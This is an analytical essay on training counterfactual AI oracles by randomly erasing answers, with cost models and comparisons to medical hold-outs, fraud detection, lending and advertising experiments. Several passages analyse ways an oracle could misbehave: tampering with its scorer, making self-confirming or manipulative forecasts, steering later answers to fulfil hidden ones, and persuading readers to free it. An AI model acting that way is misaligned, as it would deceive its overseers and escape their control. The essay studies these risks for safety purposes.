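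Wei Dai also changed his mind about the scorer. He had written that an oracle could not cheat a secure system that only measured the distance between its answer and the label. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical device, which a capable oracle might be able to influence. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not favour such tampering. He saw the problem as one of inner alignment, meaning whether a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on. Wei Dai then pointed out that an oracle trying to be accurate and one trying to get a good score behave identically in every training episode without tampering. Random checks on those episodes would therefore give both oracles the same results.

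## The view that rare erasures leave the learned behaviour undetermined

Sceptics extend this problem from tampering to forecasting itself, and doubt that a few scored answers can determine what an oracle learns.

*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, and commenters debated how to train one. Christiano objected to the common argument that a model won't manipulate because manipulation doesn't help it get a high reward. That argument only applies to a model that is already trying to get a high reward. He wanted arguments about selection instead, which show that some available model has the desired property and that training will find it. The case for very rare erasures mostly rests on the kind of incentive argument he objected to.

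### A reward of zero

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle a reward of zero for every answer that people read. In *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, Trazzi thought that this could "confuse learning to the point of not learning the right thing". If ε is tiny, nearly all the rewards in the oracle's history are zeros, and learning is at best extremely slow. Trazzi had the impression that Armstrong considered a zero reward equivalent to no learning, or thought that at worst it slowed learning down.

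A small example shows how the two can differ. Company 20 has an erased profit of 6. Suppose the developers use the reward 625 − (F − o)², which keeps every score in the toy problem from being negative, and the learner sees only these three lines:

- Answer 9, erased, reward 616
- Answer 6, read, reward 0
- Answer 7, read, reward 0

Taken at face value, the record makes 9 look excellent and 6 look worthless. If the system skips episodes in which the answer was read, only the first line remains, and the learner has no evidence against 6. If it also sees the true profit, that line gives it the right answer.

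The damage can be permanent. Suppose the learner always repeats the answer with the highest average reward so far. More zeros lower the average for 9 but never bring it to zero, while the averages for 6 and 7 stay at zero, so the learner keeps answering 9 forever.

Without the added 625, the three rewards are −9, 0 and 0. The same learner now drops 9 at once, because every answer that has never been erased has a perfect record. It then keeps its next answer until an erasure shows that it is wrong, which takes 1/ε questions on average. If it chooses among the whole numbers from 0 to 25, it may try 25 wrong answers before it settles on 6. At an erasure rate of one in 10,000, that would take about 250,000 questions about this one company. Adding 625 doesn't change which answer is best, but it determines whether the zeros trap the learner, as Trazzi feared, or only slow it down, as Armstrong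 expected.

Some training methods happen to avoid the problem. In the simplest form of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, each update is proportional to the reward, so a reward of zero changes nothing. Christiano described a version that compares each reward with the expected reward. In that version, a reward of zero does cause an update, and these updates cancel out on average but add noise.

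Wei Dai suggested skipping the update in episodes where people read the answer, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. The toy experiment already does this, even though the formula assigns those episodes a reward. Developers can therefore avoid the zero-reward problem, provided they record which episodes were erasures.

Skipping doesn't make the data arrive faster. Trazzi also worried that in the early period, when the oracle is guessing, it might by chance produce a message that persuades its readers to free it. Ryan Carey, another participant, replied that such a string is harmless if nobody reads it. But people read all except a fraction ε of the answers. If a random answer were as likely to be dangerous as to be erased, the odds would be about even that a dangerous one reached its readers before the oracle received its first score. This risk seems remote at any erasure rate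 that users would choose. The chance of typing one particular 20-letter message at random is about 5 × 10⁻²⁹, so the risk would be significant only if a vast number of messages were dangerous.

Wei Dai's other suggestion was to train the oracle on existing data until it is useful, and then use erasures to correct it as the world changes. Trazzi accepted this too, but thought it left little that was original, because developers would train a model in a sandbox and then use it with its weights almost fixed. Wei Dai thought the original part was that nobody sees an answer from a learning episode until the episode is over. Pre-training makes a shortage of erasures less of a problem, but it also means that most of what the oracle knows comes from records of a time when it published nothing.

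### Two futures that fit the same history

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, ask what an oracle would learn from such records, none of which contains an outcome that the oracle's own answer affected. One predictor might learn to forecast what will actually happen, and another what would happen without its answer. Both would fit the history equally well. If company 20 has always made 6, both answer 6. Once the public starts reading the forecasts, the first predictor may look for a number that will come true and answer 10.5, while the second still answers 6.

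"Without its answer" can also mean several things. The answer might exist but stay hidden, as in an erasure. The oracle might never have been built, in which case people who want a forecast might build another one, whose answer would affect the outcome. Or oracles might be impossible, which would make the imagined world very different from the real one. Old records don't distinguish between these meanings. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a random draw can produce examples of hidden answers, but not of a world in which oracles can't exist.

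Unlike old records, erasures come from the period when people rely on the oracle, so they include questions on which its answer would have changed the outcome if anyone had read it. For example, an erased answer of 10.5 for company 20 would score poorly. Hudson and Treutlein accept that training on hidden answers can therefore teach an oracle something different from training on old records, but they consider it slow, expensive and wasteful of other information.

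A few erasures may still not determine which predictor the oracle learns, because the predictors may agree on most questions. Suppose publication affects the outcome of 2% of questions, and users ask a million questions at an erasure rate of one in 10,000. About 100 questions will be erased, and the predictors will differ on about two of them. There is a 13% chance that they differ on none. In that case, the oracle could have a flawless record while giving self-confirming answers to 20,000 questions.

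Even the informative cases can fit more than one rule. If both concern company profits, the oracle might learn to ignore the effects of publication everywhere, or only when it forecasts profits. The two rules would produce different forecasts of a bank run. Which rule the oracle learns then depends on the training method's built-in biases, such as a bias towards simpler solutions.

This argument has a limit. Erasures are drawn at random, so 100 erasures without a failure make a failure rate above about 3% unlikely, whatever rule the oracle has learned. The oracle could still fail on a small share of questions, which may be the important ones, or in ways that the scores don't measure.

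One such unmeasured difference is whether an oracle aims only to give its best forecast when it answers, or aims for that forecast to match the eventual outcome. The second kind would use any later opportunity to make its forecast come true. Old records contain no such opportunities, so both kinds look the same on them, but an oracle in use has many. While an erased answer waits to be scored, people keep reading the oracle's answers to other questions, and one of those answers could push the outcome toward the hidden forecast. The scorer would then record a success, so erasures would reward this behaviour instead of exposing it.

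The danger depends on whether the oracle is "myopic", meaning it chooses each answer only for its effect on that answer's score. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that non-myopic systems might be simpler or easier for training to find. Wei Dai doubted this, because concern for later episodes does not reduce the current loss, so gradient descent should keep moving away from it. Christiano added that most learning algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, to optimizing the reward within each episode. Hudson and Treutlein find it plausible that myopia is the default, but know of no way to guarantee it. They also see some reason to expect honest forecasts, because an oracle that maximizes its score has to work out its probabilities and then calculate what to report,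 and in training the second step does not improve its score.

So the sceptical argument means that developers would be relying on the tendencies of a training method, rather than on data as they had hoped, but it doesn't make a bad oracle likely.

### Contaminated erasures and the case for ignoring them

Training on erased answers can also teach the oracle the wrong rule. Hudson and Treutlein expect users who lose an answer to ask the same question again in different words, and reading the reply contaminates the first answer's label. If this happens after half of the erasures about company 20, the oracle's answer x settles where x = 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (4.2 + 0.6x), at about 7.3. If it happens every time, x settles at 10.5, and the erasures have trained the oracle to make self-confirming predictions.

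Christiano was not sure that erasures were needed. In the discussion of Armstrong's contest, he suggested that developers could train on all the data. Ordinary training selects the settings that best predict outcomes already collected, which occurred while people were reading an earlier version's forecasts. It doesn't select settings for how well they would score by changing the world. Repeated rounds of such training do end in a self-confirming forecast, but he asked why that would be bad.

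The bank-run model from Oesterheld and colleagues gives one possible answer. Suppose each new version of the newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run that resulted from the previous version's forecast. The forecasts move toward 10% if the first is below 60%, and toward 90% if it is above 60%. No version tries to cause a run, and none has the incentive that led the score-maximizing AI to forecast a run with certainty. But if the first forecast is pessimistic enough, the bank will still probably fail. Christiano's argument removes the deliberate search for a harmful forecast, but the AI can still arrive at one by accident.

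### Which rule do trained models learn?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the general problem "goal-environment ambiguity", meaning that two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour outside it. The paper proves that training under these conditions may cause goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities but uses them for a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. The proof doesn't show how likely this is. Because the result concerns situations that differ from those in training, it applies more directly to an oracle trained on old records than to one with random erasures from its current work.

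*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested how the share of informative examples affects what a system learns. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents in simple games about finding cheese or collecting keys and opening chests. Some levels distinguished the intended goal from a similar "proxy" goal, and others did not. In the two cheese games, every training method did well on the levels that did not distinguish the goals, however common those levels were in training. Those results did not predict behaviour on the distinguishing levels, where some agents did badly at the intended goal but were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy, even though they had never been rewarded for it.

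Rare levels have little influence on an agent's average score, just as rare erasures have little influence on a predictor's average error. Minimax regret, the remedy in the paper's title, minimises the largest shortfall on any level, so a rare level can matter as much as a common one.

Chance can also decide which rule a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small language models trained from scratch to turn English statements into questions. Two rules fitted their training data. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, the correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, while a cruder rule moves the first "is" in the sentence. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the cruder one.

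The researchers trained 80 copies on each mixture of data, changing only the random seed. The scores fell into two separate groups when 10%, 90% or even 100% of the data encouraged the correct rule. When the researchers compared model sizes on the 90% mixture, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied the rules inconsistently. Most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored 0%, so the larger models were more consistent, including when they were wrong.

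An erased answer should be stronger evidence than the sentences in this experiment, because an erasure directly penalizes a wrong forecast, while the sentences only encouraged the correct rule. But results differed between seeds, so a good result from one training run may not carry over to the next, even with identical data. This is a reason to check each newly trained oracle separately.

### Oracles that consult oracles

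Erasures become far rarer when one answer depends on others. Hubinger's entry in Armstrong's contest was a plan for hard questions that people would answer by breaking them into easier ones. If the system erases the oracle's answer to a question Q, a human answers Q instead, and may ask the oracle about subquestions. An automatic system, such as a language model, then measures the distance d between the two answers:

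L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

Here M(Q) is the oracle's hidden answer and H(Q | M) is the answer the human gives with the oracle's help. The oracle learns to predict what a person with such an assistant would conclude, and those conclusions should improve as the assistant does.

The human reads the oracle's answers to the subquestions, and Wei Dai asked whether the oracle might shape them to make the human's final answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that this shouldn't matter if the oracle tries to do well only on the question in front of it, and that an oracle with wider aims would be a problem in any design. In response, Hubinger proposed rewarding the oracle only if every answer to a subquestion was erased as well.

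With independent draws, k answers are all erased with probability εᵏ. At an erasure rate of 1%, three answers are all erased one time in a million. Splitting each question into two, three times over, gives 15 answers, and the chance that all of them are erased is 10⁻³⁰. Hubinger recognized that no one could collect enough training data this way. The scheme would work only if developers could specify the oracle's goal directly, without teaching it by example, which he called a very strong assumption.

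He proposed two relaxations for developers who do need data. The first is to raise the erasure rate with each subquestion. If the rates for a chain of three answers are 1%, 50% and 90%, all three are erased about once in 222 times. If the first erasure always triggers the others, all three are erased 1% of the time.

The second is to make the reward grow exponentially with the depth of the erasures, so that most of the expected reward comes from complete ones. In a chain of three answers with a 1% erasure rate, each further level would have to multiply the reward by more than about 160. A complete erasure would be worth about 26,000 times as much as an erasure of the first answer alone, but would still happen only once in a million runs. Like dividing rewards by the erasure rate, this strengthens the incentive without supplying more data.

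Wei Dai raised a more basic objection. If every answer to a subquestion is erased, the humans have to do all the work themselves. If each question splits in two, ten levels of splitting produce 2,047 questions, and each further level roughly doubles the total. People in the erasure world would run out of time or money before they finished, so an accurate prediction of their answer would be useless. Wei Dai thought it would make more sense for the oracle to predict what some people would write after thinking normally for a while. Hubinger agreed that this was a good point. The objection undermines both relaxations, because they approximate a target that is not worth predicting.

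Hubinger then tried to stop copies of the oracle from helping one another. For each erased answer in the tree, he subtracted the average loss on the others, so that the losses added up to zero and the copies could not all gain by cooperating. But he noticed that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the answer being trained, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent makes the same updates with or without it. An oracle that reasoned about its copies would have different incentives under the two losses, but training would produce the same oracle with either one, no matter how many erasures the developers collected.

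## What a given erasure rate buys and what it costs

Each erasure denies a user an answer and gives the oracle one more training example. The argument that any positive erasure rate is enough doesn't quantify either effect. A simple model that does gives a best erasure rate that depends on how many questions users will ask.

### The best rate in a world that stays the same

Suppose users ask N questions, and each lost answer deprives them of v, the value of a perfectly accurate answer compared with no answer. At an erasure rate of ε, they lose about εN answers, for a total loss of εNv.

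The answers they do read contain errors, partly because the oracle has had only εN examples to learn from. Statisticians use "excess error" for the part of the error that more examples would remove. Suppose the squared excess error is k/(εN), so doubling the number of erasures halves it. Simple statistical models learn at about this speed. A linear model with p coefficients, trained on n examples whose outcomes have random noise of variance σ², has a squared excess error of about pσ²/n, so k is about pσ².

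Over roughly N read answers, the excess error adds up to k/ε. The total cost is then

C(ε) = εNv + k/ε

(Counting only the (1 − ε)N answers that people read subtracts a constant k, which doesn't move the minimum.) The derivative is Nv − k/ε², which is zero at

ε = √(k/(Nv))

At this rate the lost answers and the excess error cost the same amount, and the total is 2√(kNv).

If k = 100 and v = 1, the best rate for 10,000 questions is 10%, which gives 1,000 erasures and a total cost of 2,000, or 0.2 per question. For 1,000,000 questions, the best rate is 1%, which gives 10,000 erasures and a total cost of 20,000, or 0.02 per question. Multiplying the number of questions by 100 therefore divides the best rate by ten and multiplies the number of erasures by ten.

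Erasing at c times the best rate multiplies the cost by (c + 1/c)/2. A rate twice or half the best one therefore adds 25% to the cost, and a rate ten times too high or too low makes it about five times as large. With a million questions and an erasure rate of one in 10,000, the cost is about 50 times the minimum.

In this model, an answer is worth less than no answer when its excess error is above v. In this example, the error stays above v until the oracle has learned from 100 erasures. At an erasure rate of one in 10,000, that takes about a million questions.

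These results rest on several simplifications. The formula assumes that every read answer is as accurate as the oracle is at the end, which is right only if all the erasures come first. That schedule would be the most efficient in an unchanging world, but it would leave all the later answers without random checks. If the system spreads its erasures evenly, the early answers are worse than the late ones, and the best rate for a million questions rises from 1% to between 2% and 3%, depending on how badly an untrained oracle does. Slower learning also requires more erasures. If the excess error fell only as the inverse square root of the number of examples, the best number of erasures would grow as N^(2/3) instead of N^(1/2).

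The model also treats all questions as equally valuable and informative. It leaves out the lasting gap between erased and read outcomes, assumes the erasure world stays the same at every erasure rate, and counts erasures only as training data, not as checks.

### A world that changes

Examples go out of date, which limits how rare users can make erasures, even when they have many questions. In the formula above, the best rate falls toward zero as N grows, but the formula doesn't account for old examples becoming less useful while users wait for more to accumulate. A company's profit in one year, for instance, is a weaker guide to its profit five years later, after its competitors and products have changed.

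Suppose the correct answer moves by d from one question to the next, in a way the oracle can't predict, and the oracle learns only from the last W questions. It then has εW examples, and the oldest is out of date by dW. Its error is roughly

k/(εW) + d²W²

A longer window supplies more examples but makes them staler. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives W³ = k/(2εd²), and putting this back into the formula gives a lowest achievable error of

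3(kd/2)^(2/3) ε^(−2/3)

The error does not depend on the total number of questions, so a longer run does not make up for a tiny erasure rate. Making the erasure rate 1,000 times smaller makes the error 100 times larger.

The table shows the difference for a million questions with k = 100 and d = 0.00001, so the correct answer moves by 1 over 100,000 questions.

| Erasure rate | Error if nothing changes | Error with drift | Erasures in the best window |
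|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.09 | 1,710 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.41 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.9 | 79 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 8.8 | 17 |

With v = 1, a read answer is worth less than no answer once the error exceeds 1. With drift, the error exceeds 1 at any erasure rate below about 0.26%. Users who erase one answer in 1,000 would therefore do better to switch the oracle off, even after a million questions.

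When the value of the lost answers is included, the best erasure rate in this example is about 7%, however long the oracle runs. The best rate falls if users ask questions more often, because less changes between questions. If they asked ten times as many questions a year, d would fall to a tenth of its value and the best rate to about 3%.

The exponent depends on how the world changes. If the correct answer wanders at random instead of moving steadily in one direction, the squared drift grows in proportion to W rather than W². The best achievable error then grows as ε^(−1/2), so an erasure rate 1,000 times smaller means about 32 times the error. A trend that the oracle can learn and extrapolate adds less error, because d covers only the changes the oracle fails to predict.

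### Slow questions and important answers

Some questions take a long time to produce a score. If an oracle forecasts a company's profit a year ahead, an erased answer becomes a training example only after that year has passed. Even the newest example is then a year old. If users ask D questions during the wait, the error becomes

k/(εW) + d²(W + D)²

With the same values of k and d, an erasure rate of 1% and 50,000 questions a year, the lowest achievable error rises from 0.41 to about 0.96, so the answers lose nearly all their value. Neither erasing more answers nor asking more questions can bring the error below 0.25, the squared drift over one year, because neither affects how much the world changes in that time.

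People also usually ask fewer long-range questions. A government that asks 100 one-year questions a year and erases 1% of the answers gets its first scored answer after about two years on average, then about one more each year.

Users will also want to choose which answers they lose. Erasing only answers to questions nobody cares much about reduces the loss, but leaves the oracle with no examples of the questions that matter. This violates the condition statisticians call overlap, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of erasure and some chance of reaching a reader.

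The cost formula suggests a milder compromise, which is to erase fewer answers to important questions, but only when losing an answer is worse, relative to getting a wrong one, than it is for other questions. A flood warning may be such a case, since a rough warning is much better than none. Suppose the oracle has to learn the important questions separately from the rest. If losing an answer to one of them is 100 times as bad, and a wrong answer is no worse than before, the best erasure rate for that group falls by a factor of ten, for example from 1% to 0.1%. But errors usually matter more on important questions too. If both losing an answer and getting a wrong one are 100 times as bad, the best rate doesn't change, because the factor of 100 multiplies the whole formula.

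### Hold-out groups in medicine

Organisations that use predictive models already face a version of this choice. Some deliberately don't use the model's prediction in a hold-out group of cases, so they can see what would have happened without the model.

In medicine, the need arises because acting on a successful risk score changes the data used to train its replacement. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. If it shows that a drug raises the risk, doctors take patients off the drug and fewer of them are admitted. This response undermines the original forecasts, unlike the self-confirming forecast of a profit. A new score trained on the later records will then underestimate the drug's danger.

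Repeating the update doesn't fix this. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 50% risk if untreated and 10% if treated, whose doctors treat in proportion to the assessed risk. A score repeatedly retrained on the results of its own use might settle at 30%, which leads to milder treatment than the patient needs. If the doctors' response is linear, the first four scores would be about 50%, 17%, 39% and 24%. Liley and colleagues proved that if the response is strong enough, successive scores end up alternating between two values. In this example, a response 1.5 times as strong would be enough.

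One remedy they propose is a hold-out set of patients for whom nobody calculates the score, so doctors treat them without it. Developers train the next score on these patients' outcomes, so it estimates the risk without a score, which here is 50%. This risk is the medical equivalent of E(F | E), the quantity that a counterfactual oracle reports.

The obvious objection is that the held-out patients lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore worked out how many patients to hold out. If a is the average cost for a patient without a score, and b(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was trained on n held-out patients, then the total cost for N patients is

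an + b(n)(N − n)

If b(n) has the form b₀ + k/n, the cost formula is the earlier one with v = a − b₀ and some constants added, so the best hold-out size again grows as √N. They also prove that the best size is always larger than the number of patients needed to make the score as good as ordinary care. Because the cost rises more steeply below the best size than above it, they advise choosing a size that may be too large over one that may be too small.

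They also considered a changing population, with N patients arriving in each unit of time. Under their assumptions, if developers regularly update the score from a hold-out set, the total cost grows no faster than about N^(2/3). If they never update the score, or retrain it on patients whose doctors used it, the cost grows at least in proportion to N, because some error remains in every patient's score however many patients there are.

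Their worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. In a population of 5 million, with about 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, the best hold-out size was 10,271 of 400,000 women, or 2.6% (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases over the five years (8,164, against 8,172). The published figures imply roughly 15 to 35 extra cases among the women held out.

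Nobody actually withheld scores from these women. The researchers had no access to the original patient data, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble it to estimate how fast the score would learn. The example shows that the best rate can be a few percent in a realistic setting, but it doesn't test that prediction in a hospital.

The ethical argument for a hold-out set is that without one, the score becomes inaccurate for everybody, which spreads the harm more widely. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this argument fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, which amounts to making *a* infinite. They also reject training on patients who received a score but no treatment instead of using a hold-out set. Doctors chose not to treat those patients, so they are not a random sample. An oracle's users would face the same problem if they trained it on forecasts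 that people happened to ignore.

In a medical hold-out group, one patient's score has little effect on another patient's health, so a hospital can hold out thousands of similar people at once and learn from each one. But a forecast about a national economy reaches everybody and concerns a single outcome, so erasing it yields only one example.

### Payments and insurance claims

Companies that block suspected fraud have a related problem, because nobody can find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, describes how the payments company Stripe dealt with this. Manapat says that a model trained a year after the first one, with the same method and the same amount of data, looked much worse. He attributed the drop to the earlier model, which had removed much of the fraud from the new training data,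 rather than to fraudsters adapting.

The remedy was to let through some payments that the model would have blocked. Manapat illustrated it with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 have high fraud scores, and the system releases a random 5% of these. If 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments turn out to be fraudulent, about 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments are fraudulent. If another 10,000 frauds had low scores and went through, the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Each released payment counts 20 times in training the next model, because it represents 20 payments that the model would have blocked.

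In this example, the company lets through 4,000 frauds that it could have stopped. To reduce that number, Manapat recommended releasing payments less often as their fraud score rises. The company learns more from releasing a payment just above the threshold, which is a close call, than one with the maximum score, which is almost certainly fraudulent. It might release only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of the payments with the maximum score. Its risk team could set a budget, such as $10,000 a month, for fraud that it lets through on purpose.

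When Stripe first tracked its model's accuracy over a moving 90-day window, very low release rates made the estimates unstable. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so the estimate jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. Dividing an oracle's rewards by a very small erasure rate causes the same kind of instability.

Another problem for Stripe was that a fraudster whose card fails will often try again, so the attempts are not independent. Manapat solved this by making one random decision for the whole checkout session, and releasing or blocking every attempt in it. An oracle's users could likewise make a single draw for a question and all its rewordings, to prevent the contamination that Hudson and Treutlein expected. Recognising that two questions are the same would be harder.

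Stripe also has to wait for its labels, because cardholders can take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge. In Manapat's example, the developers therefore leave out the most recent 60 days of data. That is shorter than the wait to check a one-year forecast, but it still means every new model starts two months out of date.

Insurers make a similar mistake if they investigate only the claims that look suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that they can learn the wrong signs of fraud this way, because they never check the claims their current model rates as low-risk. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk of fraud. Testing this on real claims would be difficult because it would require a random sample of claims that an insurer had fully investigated, and such samples are hard to find.

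In fraud detection, the company withholds an action rather than a prediction. It still calculates the score, which the customer never sees. The company also learns whether each payment it allows was fraudulent, so in the example it gets labels for 900,000 of the million payments without an experiment. An oracle gets no usable labels from the answers that people read, so erasures have to cover all its questions, not just the doubtful tenth.

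### Loans

Lenders don't find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from LendingClub, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans, 16% of which defaulted, and rejected 337,277 applications. Without further assumptions, the data only show that the default rate would have been between 2% and 89% if the company had lent to everyone. Recording more rejections of the same kind would not narrow this range.

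A lender can avoid this by approving some applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) studied small loans in Spain from the company Monedo, which had randomly approved 1,967 of the 59,593 applications in the dataset. Of these random loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of normally accepted loans. The random group therefore contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normally accepted loans would have.

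The random group's share of the company's business probably wasn't 3%, because the dataset seems to contain too many accepted loans. Of the other applications in the dataset, 69% had been successful, whereas the paper gives Monedo's past acceptance rate as 20–40%. With the dataset's mixture, the overall bad rate could not exceed 58%, even if every rejected applicant had defaulted. The cost per random loan is clearer than how often the company made such loans.

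Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans from Monedo's experiment to see how well other ways of evaluating a scoring model worked. They measured how well a model ranked applicants by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Testing on accepted loans alone gave estimates that missed the true value of about 0.80 by 0.12, a large error on that scale. In a simulation, the same kind of test predicted that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, when the true figure was about 21%.

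Lenders can also limit how risky their random loans are. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) models a lender that controls both how often it accepts applicants below its usual threshold and how far below it will go. This limits losses while still correcting a threshold that is too high. But the lender learns nothing directly about applicants below the lower limit, just as an oracle learns nothing directly about questions exempt from erasure.

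A random loan is also a bigger intervention than an erasure. It gives somebody money and creates the debt whose repayment the lender then observes. An erasure only keeps people from learning a number, and the outcome would have occurred in some form anyway. Erasures therefore do less harm when the forecast would have had little effect on anyone's decisions, but those are also the cases in which a counterfactual oracle is least necessary.

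### Advertising

Advertising has the longest record of large experiments of this kind, because advertisers and search engines see results within moments and a bad choice does very little harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reports an early example from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. An advertisement needed a minimum score to get a prominent place on the page, and the system multiplied this minimum by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. Compared with a control group, these pages showed slightly more advertisements in prominent places, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

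The researchers then reweighted the data to estimate what would have happened under other settings. They checked one estimate against a separate group of pages with the minimum reduced by about 18%, and it matched closely. For settings that the experiment had rarely tried, a few pages received enormous weights, as at Stripe. The researchers discarded the pages with the largest weights and widened the margin of error to allow for whatever those pages might have shown. An oracle's developers could do the same for questions with very few erasures, so that they would at least know how uncertain their estimates were.

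The Bing experiment cost little partly because it changed each page only slightly. An erasure can't be made small in the same way, because people either see the forecast or they don't.

*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies a more recent experiment, in which an Android app store kept a permanent group of users outside its adaptive system. The system decided how many advertisements to show above the search results for 90% of users. The other 10% always saw a fixed number, with 5% of all users seeing one advertisement and 1% each seeing two, three, four, five or six. The store had 22.3 million users and 77.6 million searches over 22 days in December 2023.

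Revenue per user, in units scaled to hide the actual amounts, was 36.13 under the adaptive system and 35.47 for the store as a whole. Holding out 10% of users therefore cost about 1.8% of revenue. The number of apps installed barely changed. More than three-quarters of the lost revenue came from the 5% of users who always saw a single advertisement, which earned the store much less than the adaptive system did. The cost of a hold-out group thus depends on what its members get instead of the adaptive system, as well as on its size.

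This experiment also shows why a system must keep collecting fresh data. The best fixed number of advertisements was three in an earlier 66-day trial but five during the later deployment. Advertisers came and went, and the best choice for a search on a brand name depended on whether that brand was advertising at the time. The adaptive system therefore used only the last three days of data, a real example of the short window W in the drift calculation. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan also proved an upper limit on how much the system loses by lagging behind such changes, which rises with the amount of change.

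The groups were permanent because the number of advertisements can affect how people search later. A random choice for each search would have mixed these effects together. An ordinary erasure hides one answer from people who have read many others, so it is more like a random choice for each search than a permanent group.

Amazon uses randomised trials on a still larger scale. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes a database of hundreds of thousands of trials measuring the effects of advertising campaigns. The company trains models on these results and applies them to similar, untested campaigns. It chooses which campaigns to test so that they represent all its advertising products while keeping the lost business small. These aims conflict, because testing only where little business is at stake would make the sample unrepresentative. An oracle's users face the same problem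 if they erase only unimportant answers.

Data can run short even in an app store that handles about 3.5 million searches a day. The store's adaptive system made its own choice only when it had at least 100 recent searches for the same phrase. In 21% of searches it had fewer, so it used a default of four advertisements. An oracle that answers a few thousand varied questions a year would have far fewer recent examples of any one kind, and would need a much higher erasure rate to collect enough of them.

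## Whether the erasure world changes as erasures become rarer

The calculations so far have treated the erasure world as fixed. Company 20 makes 6 when nobody reads its forecast, whether the system erases one answer in ten or one in a million. But the outcome of an erasure may depend on how rare erasures are. To allow for this, write the oracle's target as a function of the rate:

T(ε) = E(F | E, at erasure rate ε)

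If T is the same at every erasure rate, rarer erasures only mean less data. If T varies with the rate, an oracle that has learned T(10%) perfectly may still be wrong about T(0.01%). T could change because a missing answer becomes evidence of something else, because people get worse at managing without an answer, or because they use something different in its place.

### Answers that go missing by accident

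Random draws are not the only way to lose an answer. A server may crash, or an intruder may delete a forecast. If such faults hide answers with probability q, their share of all missing answers is about

q/(q + ε)

Suppose q is one in 100,000 and the circumstances that cause faults are bad for business, so that company 20 makes 2 instead of 6 when they occur. The table shows what an oracle would learn to answer if its developers scored it whenever an answer went missing.

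| Erasure rate | Share of missing answers due to faults | Answer for company 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 6.00 |
| 0.01% | 9% | 5.64 |
| 0.001% | 50% | 4.00 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 91% | 2.36 |

At the lowest erasure rate, the oracle is mostly predicting the profits of a company in trouble. In the toy problem, publishing a forecast of 2.36 instead of 6 reduces the company's profit from 7.8 to about 5.6. Keeping the oracle's error below 0.1 in this problem requires an erasure rate at least 39 times the fault rate, or about one in 2,600.

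Developers can avoid most of this by scoring an answer only when a log records that the random draw selected it. A crash then produces no training example. The formula still applies, but q now stands for the probability of a false log entry. If two logs each have a false entry one time in 100,000, and their errors are independent, both are wrong one time in 10 billion. If erasures occur one time in a million, false entries would make up 0.01% of apparent erasures. But the errors may not be independent, because an intruder who can alter one log may be able to alter both.

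### Changing the future but not the past

Even with perfect logs, an oracle might treat an erasure as a clue about earlier events. In a thought experiment that shows where such reasoning can lead, an agent gives zero probability to President Kennedy's assassination. If it had run his security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. If it saw the films and the body afterwards, it would suspect forgery, a double and a vast conspiracy.

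Over time, though, its behaviour would become more normal. A conspiracy this thorough will presumably fake the next piece of evidence too, so the agent would start to expect what everyone else expects. After a long enough investigation, it might conclude that the gunman missed and Kennedy died at the same moment from an unrelated cause. By then its predictions would be almost the same as other people's, though its belief about the past would still be false.

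A counterfactual oracle needs the opposite. Assuming an erasure should change its view of what happens next, while leaving its view of everything before the draw alone. For any earlier event B and later event A, the condition is

P(B | E) ≈ P(B), while P(A | E) may differ from P(A)

A truly random draw meets this condition because nothing in the past determines the result. Designers could use a quantum event or the noise on a wire. A chaotic process would also work, provided the oracle can't work out which earlier conditions lead to an erasure. If it can, it can also infer something about those conditions from the assumption that nobody reads its answer.

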